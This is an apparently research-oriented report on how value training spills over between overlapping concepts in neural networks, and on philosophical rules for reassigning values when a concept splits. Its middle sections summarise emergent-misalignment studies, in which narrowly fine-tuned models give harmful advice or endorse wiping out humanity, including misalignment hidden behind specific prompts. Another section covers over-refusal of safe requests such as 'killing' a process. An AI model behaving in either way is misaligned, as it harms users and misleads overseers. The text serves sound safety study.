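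## What happens to values when a network merges distinct concepts?

When two concepts share part of a network's representation, training that changes the value of one can also change the value of the other. This is called spillover, and developers often want it. For example, a model that learns to refuse requests for one kind of weapon should also refuse requests for similar ones. Spillover does harm when people value the two concepts differently.

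A network can merge concepts partly or completely. In superposition, each feature has its own direction, but the directions overlap because there are more features than dimensions. In a shared representation, the network uses a single feature for things that people consider distinct.

### How overlap spreads a change

Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) be the directions of two features. Both have length 1, and their dot product is

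a·b = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Adding 2a to the activations raises the reading along a by 2. It also raises the reading along b by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even though the second feature is no more present in the input than before.

Training can shift a value in the same way. Suppose a readout scores activations x as w·x, and developers train it to score the first feature higher. An example that contains only this feature has x = a, so a training step that raises the example's score moves w towards a. If training changes w to w + 2a, the first feature's score rises by 2 and the second's by 1.2, although no training example contained the second feature.

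Adding (2, −1.5) to w instead avoids this, since it raises the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged (2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0). Training favors this update only if the data also include the second feature with its old score. If the network uses one direction for both features, no such update exists, because every linear readout treats them alike. One can therefore test in practice how far the concepts have merged by checking whether contrasting examples can separate the two values.

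A merged feature gives both kinds of case the same compromise score. If 90% of the cases should score 10 and the rest should score −10, the single score with the smallest average squared error is 8, the same weighted average that the averaging condition would give. Every case in the minority then scores 8 instead of −10.

Superposition forces some overlap, but the overlap can be small in a wide layer. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap. If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product with an absolute value of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This is 0.5 for three features in two dimensions, but only about 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Many small overlaps can still add up when many features are active, but an overlap as large as 0.6 in a wide layer probably has a cause other than lack of space.

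Networks often merge features because the features occur together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because the data make it natural. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes arrangements in which overlap between correlated features reinforces the signal and so helps the network. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), correlated features sometimes merged into one, much as they do through hedging in a narrow dictionary.

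Overlap can also stay harmless until two features occur together. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is right whenever only one is present. When both are present, they cancel and the decoder detects neither. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur in about one in 10,000, so ordinary testing could easily miss the error.

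But more superposition does not always make a network more fragile. Bereska and colleagues tested the idea that overlapping features make image classifiers vulnerable to tiny changes in the input chosen to mislead them. Training against such attacks sometimes made a network more robust while increasing the number of features it used.

### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case of spillover in language models is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They took finished chat models and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the flaws were not disclosed in the answers.

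The team then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or recommended wiping out humanity. A separate language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was coherent.

According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), about 20% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to eight such questions were misaligned. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 but only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model specialised in code. The effect is therefore broad in content, but its size varies greatly between models.

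Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The teaching version is the more informative control. Its answers are identical to those in the harmful dataset, so the models cannot simply have merged "insecure code" with "harm". But the same answer implies different things about the assistant in the two datasets, because giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for is helpful, while slipping it to an unsuspecting user is a betrayal. Betley and colleagues suggested that the models had responded to this difference in apparent intention.

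Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that the separation was incomplete. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version, which were still almost never misaligned on the plain questions. When the team wrapped the questions in text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%), so this result may not hold for every model.

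Many datasets besides insecure code have this effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and also by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found it after training models to stop refusing requests in one narrow area.

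Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. A liking for bad recorder playing has no bearing on how to treat people, so it is hard to see this as a value generalising as anyone intended. The model seems to have connected odd taste with bad character, which looks more like a merge of two concepts.

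A single misalignment rate can hide such differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in which behaviours had become worse. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models were hardly affected, so the bad answers caused the changes, not fine-tuning itself. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences in behaviour may be noise.

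### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the concept that connects insecure code to bad advice. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active each latent was before and after harmful fine-tuning. From the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most, they selected the ten that best controlled misalignment when they added each latent's direction to the activations or subtracted it.

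The most effective latent, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that told a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. The change in this one latent separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

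On this account, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its initial training on text. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, because such a character would write insecure code, and the model also acquires that character's other behaviors. In this report's terms, the developers regard insecure code and bad medical advice as separate concepts, while part of the network treats both as signs of one kind of speaker. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

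The persona involves more than one latent, though. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while strengthening a satire latent could increase them. Models trained on insecure code showed a different pattern of latents than models trained on bad advice, and were more likely to mention a desire for control.

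*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes emergent misalignment to fine-tuning eroding earlier safety training, without strengthening anything new. Erosion cannot fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt measured both processes in Qwen models and found that erosion was large but also occurred without emergent misalignment, while movement towards the persona occurred only with it.

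### An easier lesson to learn

The persona account doesn't explain why the model becomes harmful in general instead of only learning to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the broad solution is easier to learn, because being generally harmful reduces the training loss more efficiently than being harmful only in code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some support. It reports that none of the 29 learning-rate schedules tested on one model and one dataset produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well while being less misaligned elsewhere.

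Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method also matters. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code using LoRA at low rank, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights on the same data. The activations also moved towards the persona direction with LoRA and slightly away from it with full training.

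They attribute this to capacity. LoRA trains only a small addition to the weights, which cannot easily encode the details of writing flawed code, so strengthening an existing persona is easier. Full training has enough capacity to learn the narrow task directly, without the persona. If so, the network could keep insecure code and general malice separate, and LoRA training merged them because that was the easier way to fit the data.

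This does not hold for every dataset. Full training on bad medical advice still made about 22% of the answers misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona direction during that training, the rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Suppressing a direction during training may therefore be a mistake, even if that direction contributes to misalignment in the finished model. The study covers one model family, and some of its results come from a single training run.

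### Closeness to the training data

If overlapping directions cause the spillover, it should be strongest for prompts that the network already represents much like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before any harmful training, they measured the cosine distance between each of 822 ordinary chat prompts and the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had another language model rate how evil the answers were.

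The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got more evil answers. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because the team averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result, but the pattern held across many layers.

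The format of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as programming exercises with the same content, the resulting models were much less misaligned on ordinary questions. Across all their format comparisons, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. A moral lesson learned correctly would not depend on whether the bad advice came as a sentence or as a line of code, so this is evidence that some of the spillover depends on similarities unrelated to the value.

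The same study provides evidence against the idea of a single evil persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment direction learned from bad medical advice was similar to the one learned from bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated to the one learned from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

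Li and colleagues also told unmodified models to act evil. These models gave evil answers more often than the fine-tuned ones, but distance from the training data made no difference on average. If fine-tuning simply switched on the same character, its effects should have been equally uniform. Wang and colleagues found the toxic latent in all their misaligned models, but they studied GPT-4o, and their models also differed in which latents were active. Both sets of results are consistent with each dataset strengthening a different mixture of several related features.

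Closeness alone doesn't show that superposition is responsible. Two prompts can be close because their features overlap by accident or because they have something in common. Minegishi and colleagues reported in 2026 that emergent misalignment depends on how close the features strengthened by training are to harmful ones, which fits either explanation. A better test would use pairs of features that are close but never occur together and have unrelated meanings. Spillover between them would point to interference, while spillover only between features with related meanings would point to a shared concept.

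### What reduces the spillover

Wang and colleagues found that a little good data reverses the effect. When they trained a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well (0.5%), although the model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code. Further training can therefore separate the broad misalignment from the narrow habit of writing insecure code, which would be difficult if the network had only one feature for both.

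But such quick recoveries may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the lengths were evened out, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

The misalignment can also remain in contexts that standard tests leave out. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told it to fill in its answer as Python text, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better than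 mixing, reducing the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when the team changed a question about what to do when bored on a road trip to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The good data had taught the model to limit the bad behaviour to anything related to the sea, whereas people would have limited it to poisoning.

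In a method called inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues add a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and remove it afterwards. The prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less. This nearly eliminated broad misalignment for three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow task. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them failed. The same mechanism probably explains why the teaching version of the insecure code caused so little broad misalignment.

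Inoculation has the same weakness as mixing in good data. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless system prompts, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking", could bring the misalignment back in inoculated models. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

Developers can also intervene in the activations during training. Drake and Eberstadt describe earlier work in which Casademunt and colleagues removed selected directions while Qwen's coding model learned from insecure code, which cut misalignment roughly tenfold. In their own experiments, training at right angles to the persona direction also reduced the effect of insecure code. Their result with medical advice shows that how well such methods work depends on the data, so developers would have to test them on each new dataset.

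### Refusing to kill a process

Over-refusal is a milder kind of spillover. A safety-trained model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a process, which means stopping a running program, because the request resembles one about violence. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. That model is several generations old, so the figure shows how strong the effect can be but doesn't measure how current models behave.

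Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to an excessive sensitivity to particular words. A model that can explain correctly what killing a process does must represent the difference between the two senses of "kill" somewhere, so the refusals need not mean that it has merged them. Its tendency to refuse may depend on a cruder feature, such as the presence of violent words, that both senses activate. If so, contrasting examples should be enough to correct it, as with the vectors a and b. If the network had only one feature for both senses, it would also confuse them in tasks unrelated to refusal.

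Whether a refusal is an error also depends on the request. A model that extends its refusals from one poison to another has generalised as intended, even if no training example mentioned the second poison. Safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording help to show whether the value has spread to requests that are likely to cause harm, as intended, or to requests that merely share their wording. Both kinds of prompt are needed, because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

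### What compression removes

Compressing a network can bring its concepts closer together without any new training on values. Developers compress networks to make them cheaper to run, either by pruning (setting many weights to zero) or by quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). A compressed network has less capacity for fine distinctions. Developers usually judge the result by its average accuracy, which errors on a rare subclass hardly lower.

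Hooker and colleagues found this pattern in image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Pruned networks were nearly as accurate overall as the originals, but their additional errors were concentrated in a small set of images and classes. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), also by Hooker and colleagues, studied classifiers that recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. This is the task on which Sohoni and colleagues' classifiers did worst on blond men. Compression disproportionately harmed performance on groups that were rare in the training data.

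Language models show similar gaps. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Marchisio and colleagues found that quantisation did the most harm in languages not written in the Latin alphabet. Automatic tests also understated the damage. In Japanese, performance fell by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests, but by 16% when people judged answers to realistic prompts. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues found that storing weights in four bits largely preserved safety, fairness and other aspects of trustworthiness, while pruning half the weights damaged them considerably.

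No one intends a compressed model to treat a rare subclass differently, so this is hardly a case of a value generalising as it should. But lower accuracy on the subclass does not prove that the network has merged it with its neighbours. Fitting a new linear readout with labelled examples of the subclass, much as Santurkar and colleagues did for unseen breeds, would help show whether it has. If the new readout restores the lost accuracy on held-out examples, the concepts are still separate and only the readout needs repair. If it doesn't, the distinction may remain in a form that a linear readout cannot use, or compression may have removed it, in which case changing the readout cannot restore it.

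## By what rule should a value be passed on when its concept splits?

Suppose an agent values warm things at 10 each and then learns that its concept of warmth covers two kinds of thing. Fires and radiators are warm because their molecules move fast. Chili peppers only feel warm, because a chemical in them sets off the nerves that respond to heat. Of the warm things the agent meets, 80% are hot objects and 20% are chili peppers. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules that bear on what each kind is now worth, and these sometimes conflict.

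### The inheritance rule

Under the inheritance rule, each child concept gets its parent's value unless there is a reason against it, so hot objects and chili peppers are each worth 10. The fullest defence of this rule is *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment.

In the essay's main example, a concept is reduced rather than split. People value warmth for its own sake and want the world around them to be warm. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing bouncing particles gives nobody a feeling of warmth, and some people conclude that heat was an illusion and there is nothing left to value.

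Arbital replies that this conclusion mixes a finding of physics, that heat is made of something else, with a separate value judgment, that only things basic to physics can be valuable. There was no reason to expect the universe's basic ingredients to match the categories that human emotions respond to, so people who valued only basic things would probably end up valuing nothing. The essay therefore recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, people by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

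The essay admits that consistency alone does not require this. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is someone who cares about moving particles. The argument is meant for people who have not yet decided, and it relies on their sense that losing the value altogether would be a strange response to learning some physics.

This is persuasive for heat, because every warm object contains the moving particles and nothing people valued has been lost. Chili peppers are harder, and the essay uses them as its example of a complicated rescue. By default, there would now be two valuable kinds of warm thing. But if the discovery changes how people feel about one of them, it is less obvious which kinds should inherit the value. The argument from heat does not settle this, because it shows that warmth still exists but not that both kinds ever had whatever made warmth valuable.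 If the agent valued warmth because it keeps people alive in winter, chili peppers were worth 10 only because the agent had confused them with fires.

The essay suggests two ways of finding such reasons. One is to ask what people would have valued if they had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had told them to be upset. The other is to go back to the point before a mistaken theory shaped the value. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that the fluid was what mattered. When they learn that caloric does not exist, they can return to their original liking for warmth and attach it to the correct theory, instead of looking for the most similar fluid.

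Going back can also discard too much. The essay points out that the Christian belief that God created souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery. People who later rejected that belief would hardly want to give up the opposition too. The essay leaves open which moral beliefs people should keep after rejecting the theory behind them.

Inheritance has the practical advantage that the agent doesn't need to know how common each child is. If the agent later divides hot objects into fires and radiators, each is again worth 10, and the order of the divisions doesn't matter. Engineers copy values similarly when they enlarge a network or divide a region of states, but their systems then receive feedback that can correct the copies.

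### The averaging condition

The averaging condition requires the parent's value to equal the probability-weighted average of its children's values. It comes from the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Leonard Savage's earlier theory works only if outcomes are described in every respect that matters, which leaves no room for a valued outcome to split later. Jeffrey's theory assigns values to propositions, and any proposition can be divided further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives his equation as

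Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁|p) + Des(p₂)·P(p₂|p) + …

Here Des(p) is the desirability of p, the pᵢ are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover every case, and P(pᵢ|p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. To apply this to the concept "warm", let p be the proposition that the next thing the agent meets is warm.

The equation rests on a modest requirement on preferences. If one of two incompatible possibilities is better than the other, "one or the other" must rank between them, and if they are equally good, it must be exactly as good as each. An agent that valued warm things at 10 but both hot objects and chili peppers at 12 would break this rule, because every warm thing it could meet would be worth 12.

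If hot objects are worth a and chili peppers b, the condition is

0.8a + 0.2b = 10

This is one equation with two unknowns, so any value of a will do as long as b = 50 − 4a. The table shows three solutions and what the average becomes if the proportions reverse, so that hot objects make up 20% of warm things and chili peppers 80%:

| Hot objects | Chili peppers | Average at 80% and 20% | Average at 20% and 80% |
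|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 10 | 17.5 |

All three assignments meet the averaging condition, yet they differ greatly once chili peppers become common. The condition can therefore show whether a set of values is consistent, but not which values to assign. Inheritance always meets the condition, and it is the only assignment whose average stays at 10 whatever the proportions are.

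The condition also applies only to values that an agent holds at the same time. Suppose the agent decides that chili peppers are worthless. It can restore consistency by raising hot objects to 12.5, or by leaving them at 10 and lowering the value of warm things in general to 8. Which is right depends on where the 10 came from. If the agent had estimated it from the average benefit of everything warm, the worthless chili peppers were pulling the average down, and hot objects were worth 12.5 all along. If it had been thinking only of fires, fires are still worth 10 and the value it gave to warm things was too high.

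The weights can be uncertain too. In 1966 Ethan Bolker proved that preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's conditions can be represented by a set of probabilities and desirabilities. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can sometimes fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. So someone who knew only an agent's preferences might be unable to work out the weights it was using.

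For a merge, the same equation determines the answer, because the only unknown is the value of the merged concept. Suppose hot objects are worth 12 and chili peppers 2, and the agent loses the ability to tell them apart. If 80% of these "warm things" are hot objects and 20% are chili peppers, a warm thing is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. This value is correct only for that mix. If the proportions reverse, it should fall to 4, but an agent that cannot tell the two kinds apart may not notice the change.

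Averaging works less well when concepts merge because two things turn out to be one, as with the novelist who wrote under two names. The number of books under each name is a poor guide to how much weight to give each of the reader's two judgments, since one judgment may rest on a bad review.

### De Blanc's structural translation

Inheritance and averaging both require the agent to know which old concept each new concept came from. De Blanc proposed a method for inferring this from the structure of the two ontologies.

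In his models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁ have different states but the same actions and observations.

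The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, in which case it turns a new state into a set of probabilities over old states. The value of a new state s is then the expected value of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = φ(o₁|s)·U(o₁) + φ(o₂|s)·U(o₂) + …

where φ(o|s) is the probability that the map assigns to old state o. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on how the states behave and not on their names. If the two ontologies have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to matching their states one to one.

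To find such a map, he uses a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) With good maps, each ontology can simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back. The result should be nearly the same as predicting directly in the new ontology.

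De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is 0 when Q gives the same probabilities as P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. The program chooses φ and ψ to minimise the sum, over all actions x, of

D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)

plus two terms for the observations:

D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

These observation terms follow de Blanc's verbal explanation. His printed formula has an extra matrix in each term, and the matrix dimensions are incompatible.

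De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other place has 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. He thought that it should still go to the right end, or just possibly stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected.

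De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It reached several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. In that solution, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, the second place maps to the old second place, and the fourth maps to the old third. The middle place, which has no counterpart, maps to the old second and third places with probability of about one half each. Under this map the right end has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0, as he had hoped.

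This test is easy because the agent can recognise the right end by sight. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is roughly true of the old corridor, where each of the two inner places returns to itself about 85% of the time, but the middle place of the new corridor does so only 28% of the time.

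De Blanc did not apply the method to a split like that of warmth, but it would work roughly as follows. If hot objects and chili peppers behaved alike, both would map to the old concept "warm" and both would be worth 10, as under inheritance. Suppose instead that chili peppers behaved partly like warm things and partly like things in another old category, "pungent", with a value of 0. If the map divided them equally between the two, they would be worth 5. The method can therefore give a child less than the parent's full value when the child only partly resembles the parent.

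However, the method chooses φ without using the utility function, so the resemblance it measures may have nothing to do with why the parent was valuable. If an original painting and a perfect copy look and behave alike, the method has no basis for valuing them differently, even if the owner cares a great deal about which one she has. It could also distinguish between two kinds because they behave differently in ways nobody cares about.

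De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors, possible actions and time steps stay the same. He suggested another approach in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and generalises from those to the rest.

### Where the probabilities come from

The averaging condition requires a probability for each child concept. But the agent didn't have these concepts before the split, so it had no probabilities for them. Philosophers and economists study this problem as awareness growth, in which someone begins to consider possibilities that had not occurred to them.

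Growth in awareness is usually divided into two kinds, refinement and expansion. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives the example of a person deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing what is on. She thinks the film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. If it then occurs to her that the language could be easy or difficult, each of her possibilities divides in two, which is a refinement. If it occurs to her that the film could be a drama, she adds a new possibility, which is an expansion. A split of a valued concept is a refinement. An expansion, such as a novel latent in a larger dictionary, has no obvious parent to supply a value.

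The best-known rule for both kinds is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of old possibilities to stay the same. If P is the probability before awareness grows and P⁺ the probability afterwards, then for incompatible old possibilities A and B,

P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B)

If the cinema-goer thought the film was twice as likely to be German as French, she should still think so after it occurs to her that it could be a drama.

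When a concept is refined, this rule keeps the parent's probability fixed but does not specify how to divide it between the children. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. If the patient divides C's probability equally between the variants, C1 starts at 1/8. Ruling out C2 then gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C1 1/7.

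The patient need not divide C's probability equally, however. C1 could end up with any probability from 0 to 1/4, and A would still be twice as likely as B. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, also note that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. So the 80% and 20% in the warmth example have to come from evidence about warm things or from some further assumption. Without those percentages, the averaging condition constrains the children's values even less.

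### Counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism

The ratios between old probabilities should sometimes change. In another version of Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example, the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded. Once it occurs to the cinema-goer that films differ in how difficult their language is, she expects an easy one. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before. She couldn't have worked this out earlier because she lacked the idea of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the kind of film.

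Such a change also affects values. Suppose she values a thriller at 10 and a comedy at 5 and at first thinks them equally likely, so an evening at the cinema is worth 7.5. If the probability of a thriller rises to 70%, the evening is worth 8.5, although her taste in films has not changed. The value of a parent concept can therefore shift during a split even if the agent values each child concept as much as before.

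*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives a harder pair of cases. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who lives with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, and to give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to 0.6.

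In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and a lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and the probability of a lion should fall.

The two cases have the same form. In each, a broad possibility (a tenant, tails) and a narrow one (Bob, a lion) start with equal probabilities, and a new possibility then falls under the broad one only. If you keep every old ratio, the new possibility gets a probability of zero. If you keep only some, you have to keep the narrow possibility's ratio to its rival in the shower case, but the broad one's in the coin case. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested keeping a ratio only when the new possibility is irrelevant to it, for instance because it is incompatible with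 both sides. This works in the shower case, but in the coin case it keeps heads and "lion" equally likely, so any probability given to Stonehenge makes tails more likely than heads.

Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could handle both cases, because people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant, while an old friend of Bob and his landlord would be astonished. These differences help determine how a person's probabilities should change, but they are missing from the numbers the person starts with.

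Values can be ambiguous in the same way. An agent that has encountered only fires may value both "warm" and "fire" at 10. When it first encounters chili peppers, it can keep that value for everything warm or only for fires. The two old values are equal, so they don't determine which it should do. That depends on why the agent valued fires.

*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The person first decides which new possibilities correspond to which old ones, and then carries the ratios over. Once the correspondence is settled, a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can handle cases like Mahtani's. The model leaves the choice of correspondence open, but Roussos recommends making it conservatively, by keeping earlier reasoning that the discovery has not disturbed. For values, this means the person must decide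 whether the 10 belonged to "warm" or to "fire" before applying any rule to pass it on.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that every case of awareness growth is a refinement. Someone with a wrapped book who has thought only of novels and poetry also has a third possibility, "something else". When short stories occur to her, she divides that third possibility in two. Critics reply that nobody can assign a probability to "something else" without knowing what it contains. De Canson answers that people often have evidence about it. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, it may well be neither a novel nor poetry.

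On this view, "tails" always included coins without a lion, even if you had never thought about them. This is close to Mahtani's explanation. The view would also give every new concept a parent, so the inheritance rule could apply to expansions. But the result might not be sensible, because an agent that had never thought about what "something else" contains may have given it a value of zero by default, and each new discovery would inherit that zero.

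Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for reverse Bayesianism. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, concludes that rationality constrains how we respond to new awareness much less than how we respond to new evidence.

### Why splitting a concept can pay

An agent can expect to gain by drawing a distinction even if it does not know what values the new concepts should have. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has positive expected utility. Their result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence relevant to its decision, but it covers uncertainty about one's values as well as about facts in the world.

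They illustrate the idea with an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. While the two think only of dividing it, each gains what the other loses. Once they consider different ways of dividing it, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about.

For a single agent, let A be the act it currently thinks best, with value U₀(A). The agent can divide A into two more specific acts, whose values after reflection will be u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that doing A would have meant doing the first. The theorem has two main assumptions. One is that u₁ and u₂ might differ. The other is the refinement reflection principle, which requires the current value of A to equal the value that the agent expects it to have after reflection:

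U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

where E means the expected value over everything that reflection might reveal. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above the average whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. Therefore

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = U₀(A)

The left side is the agent's expected value from reflecting and then choosing the better act, and the right side is the value of doing A without distinguishing the two.

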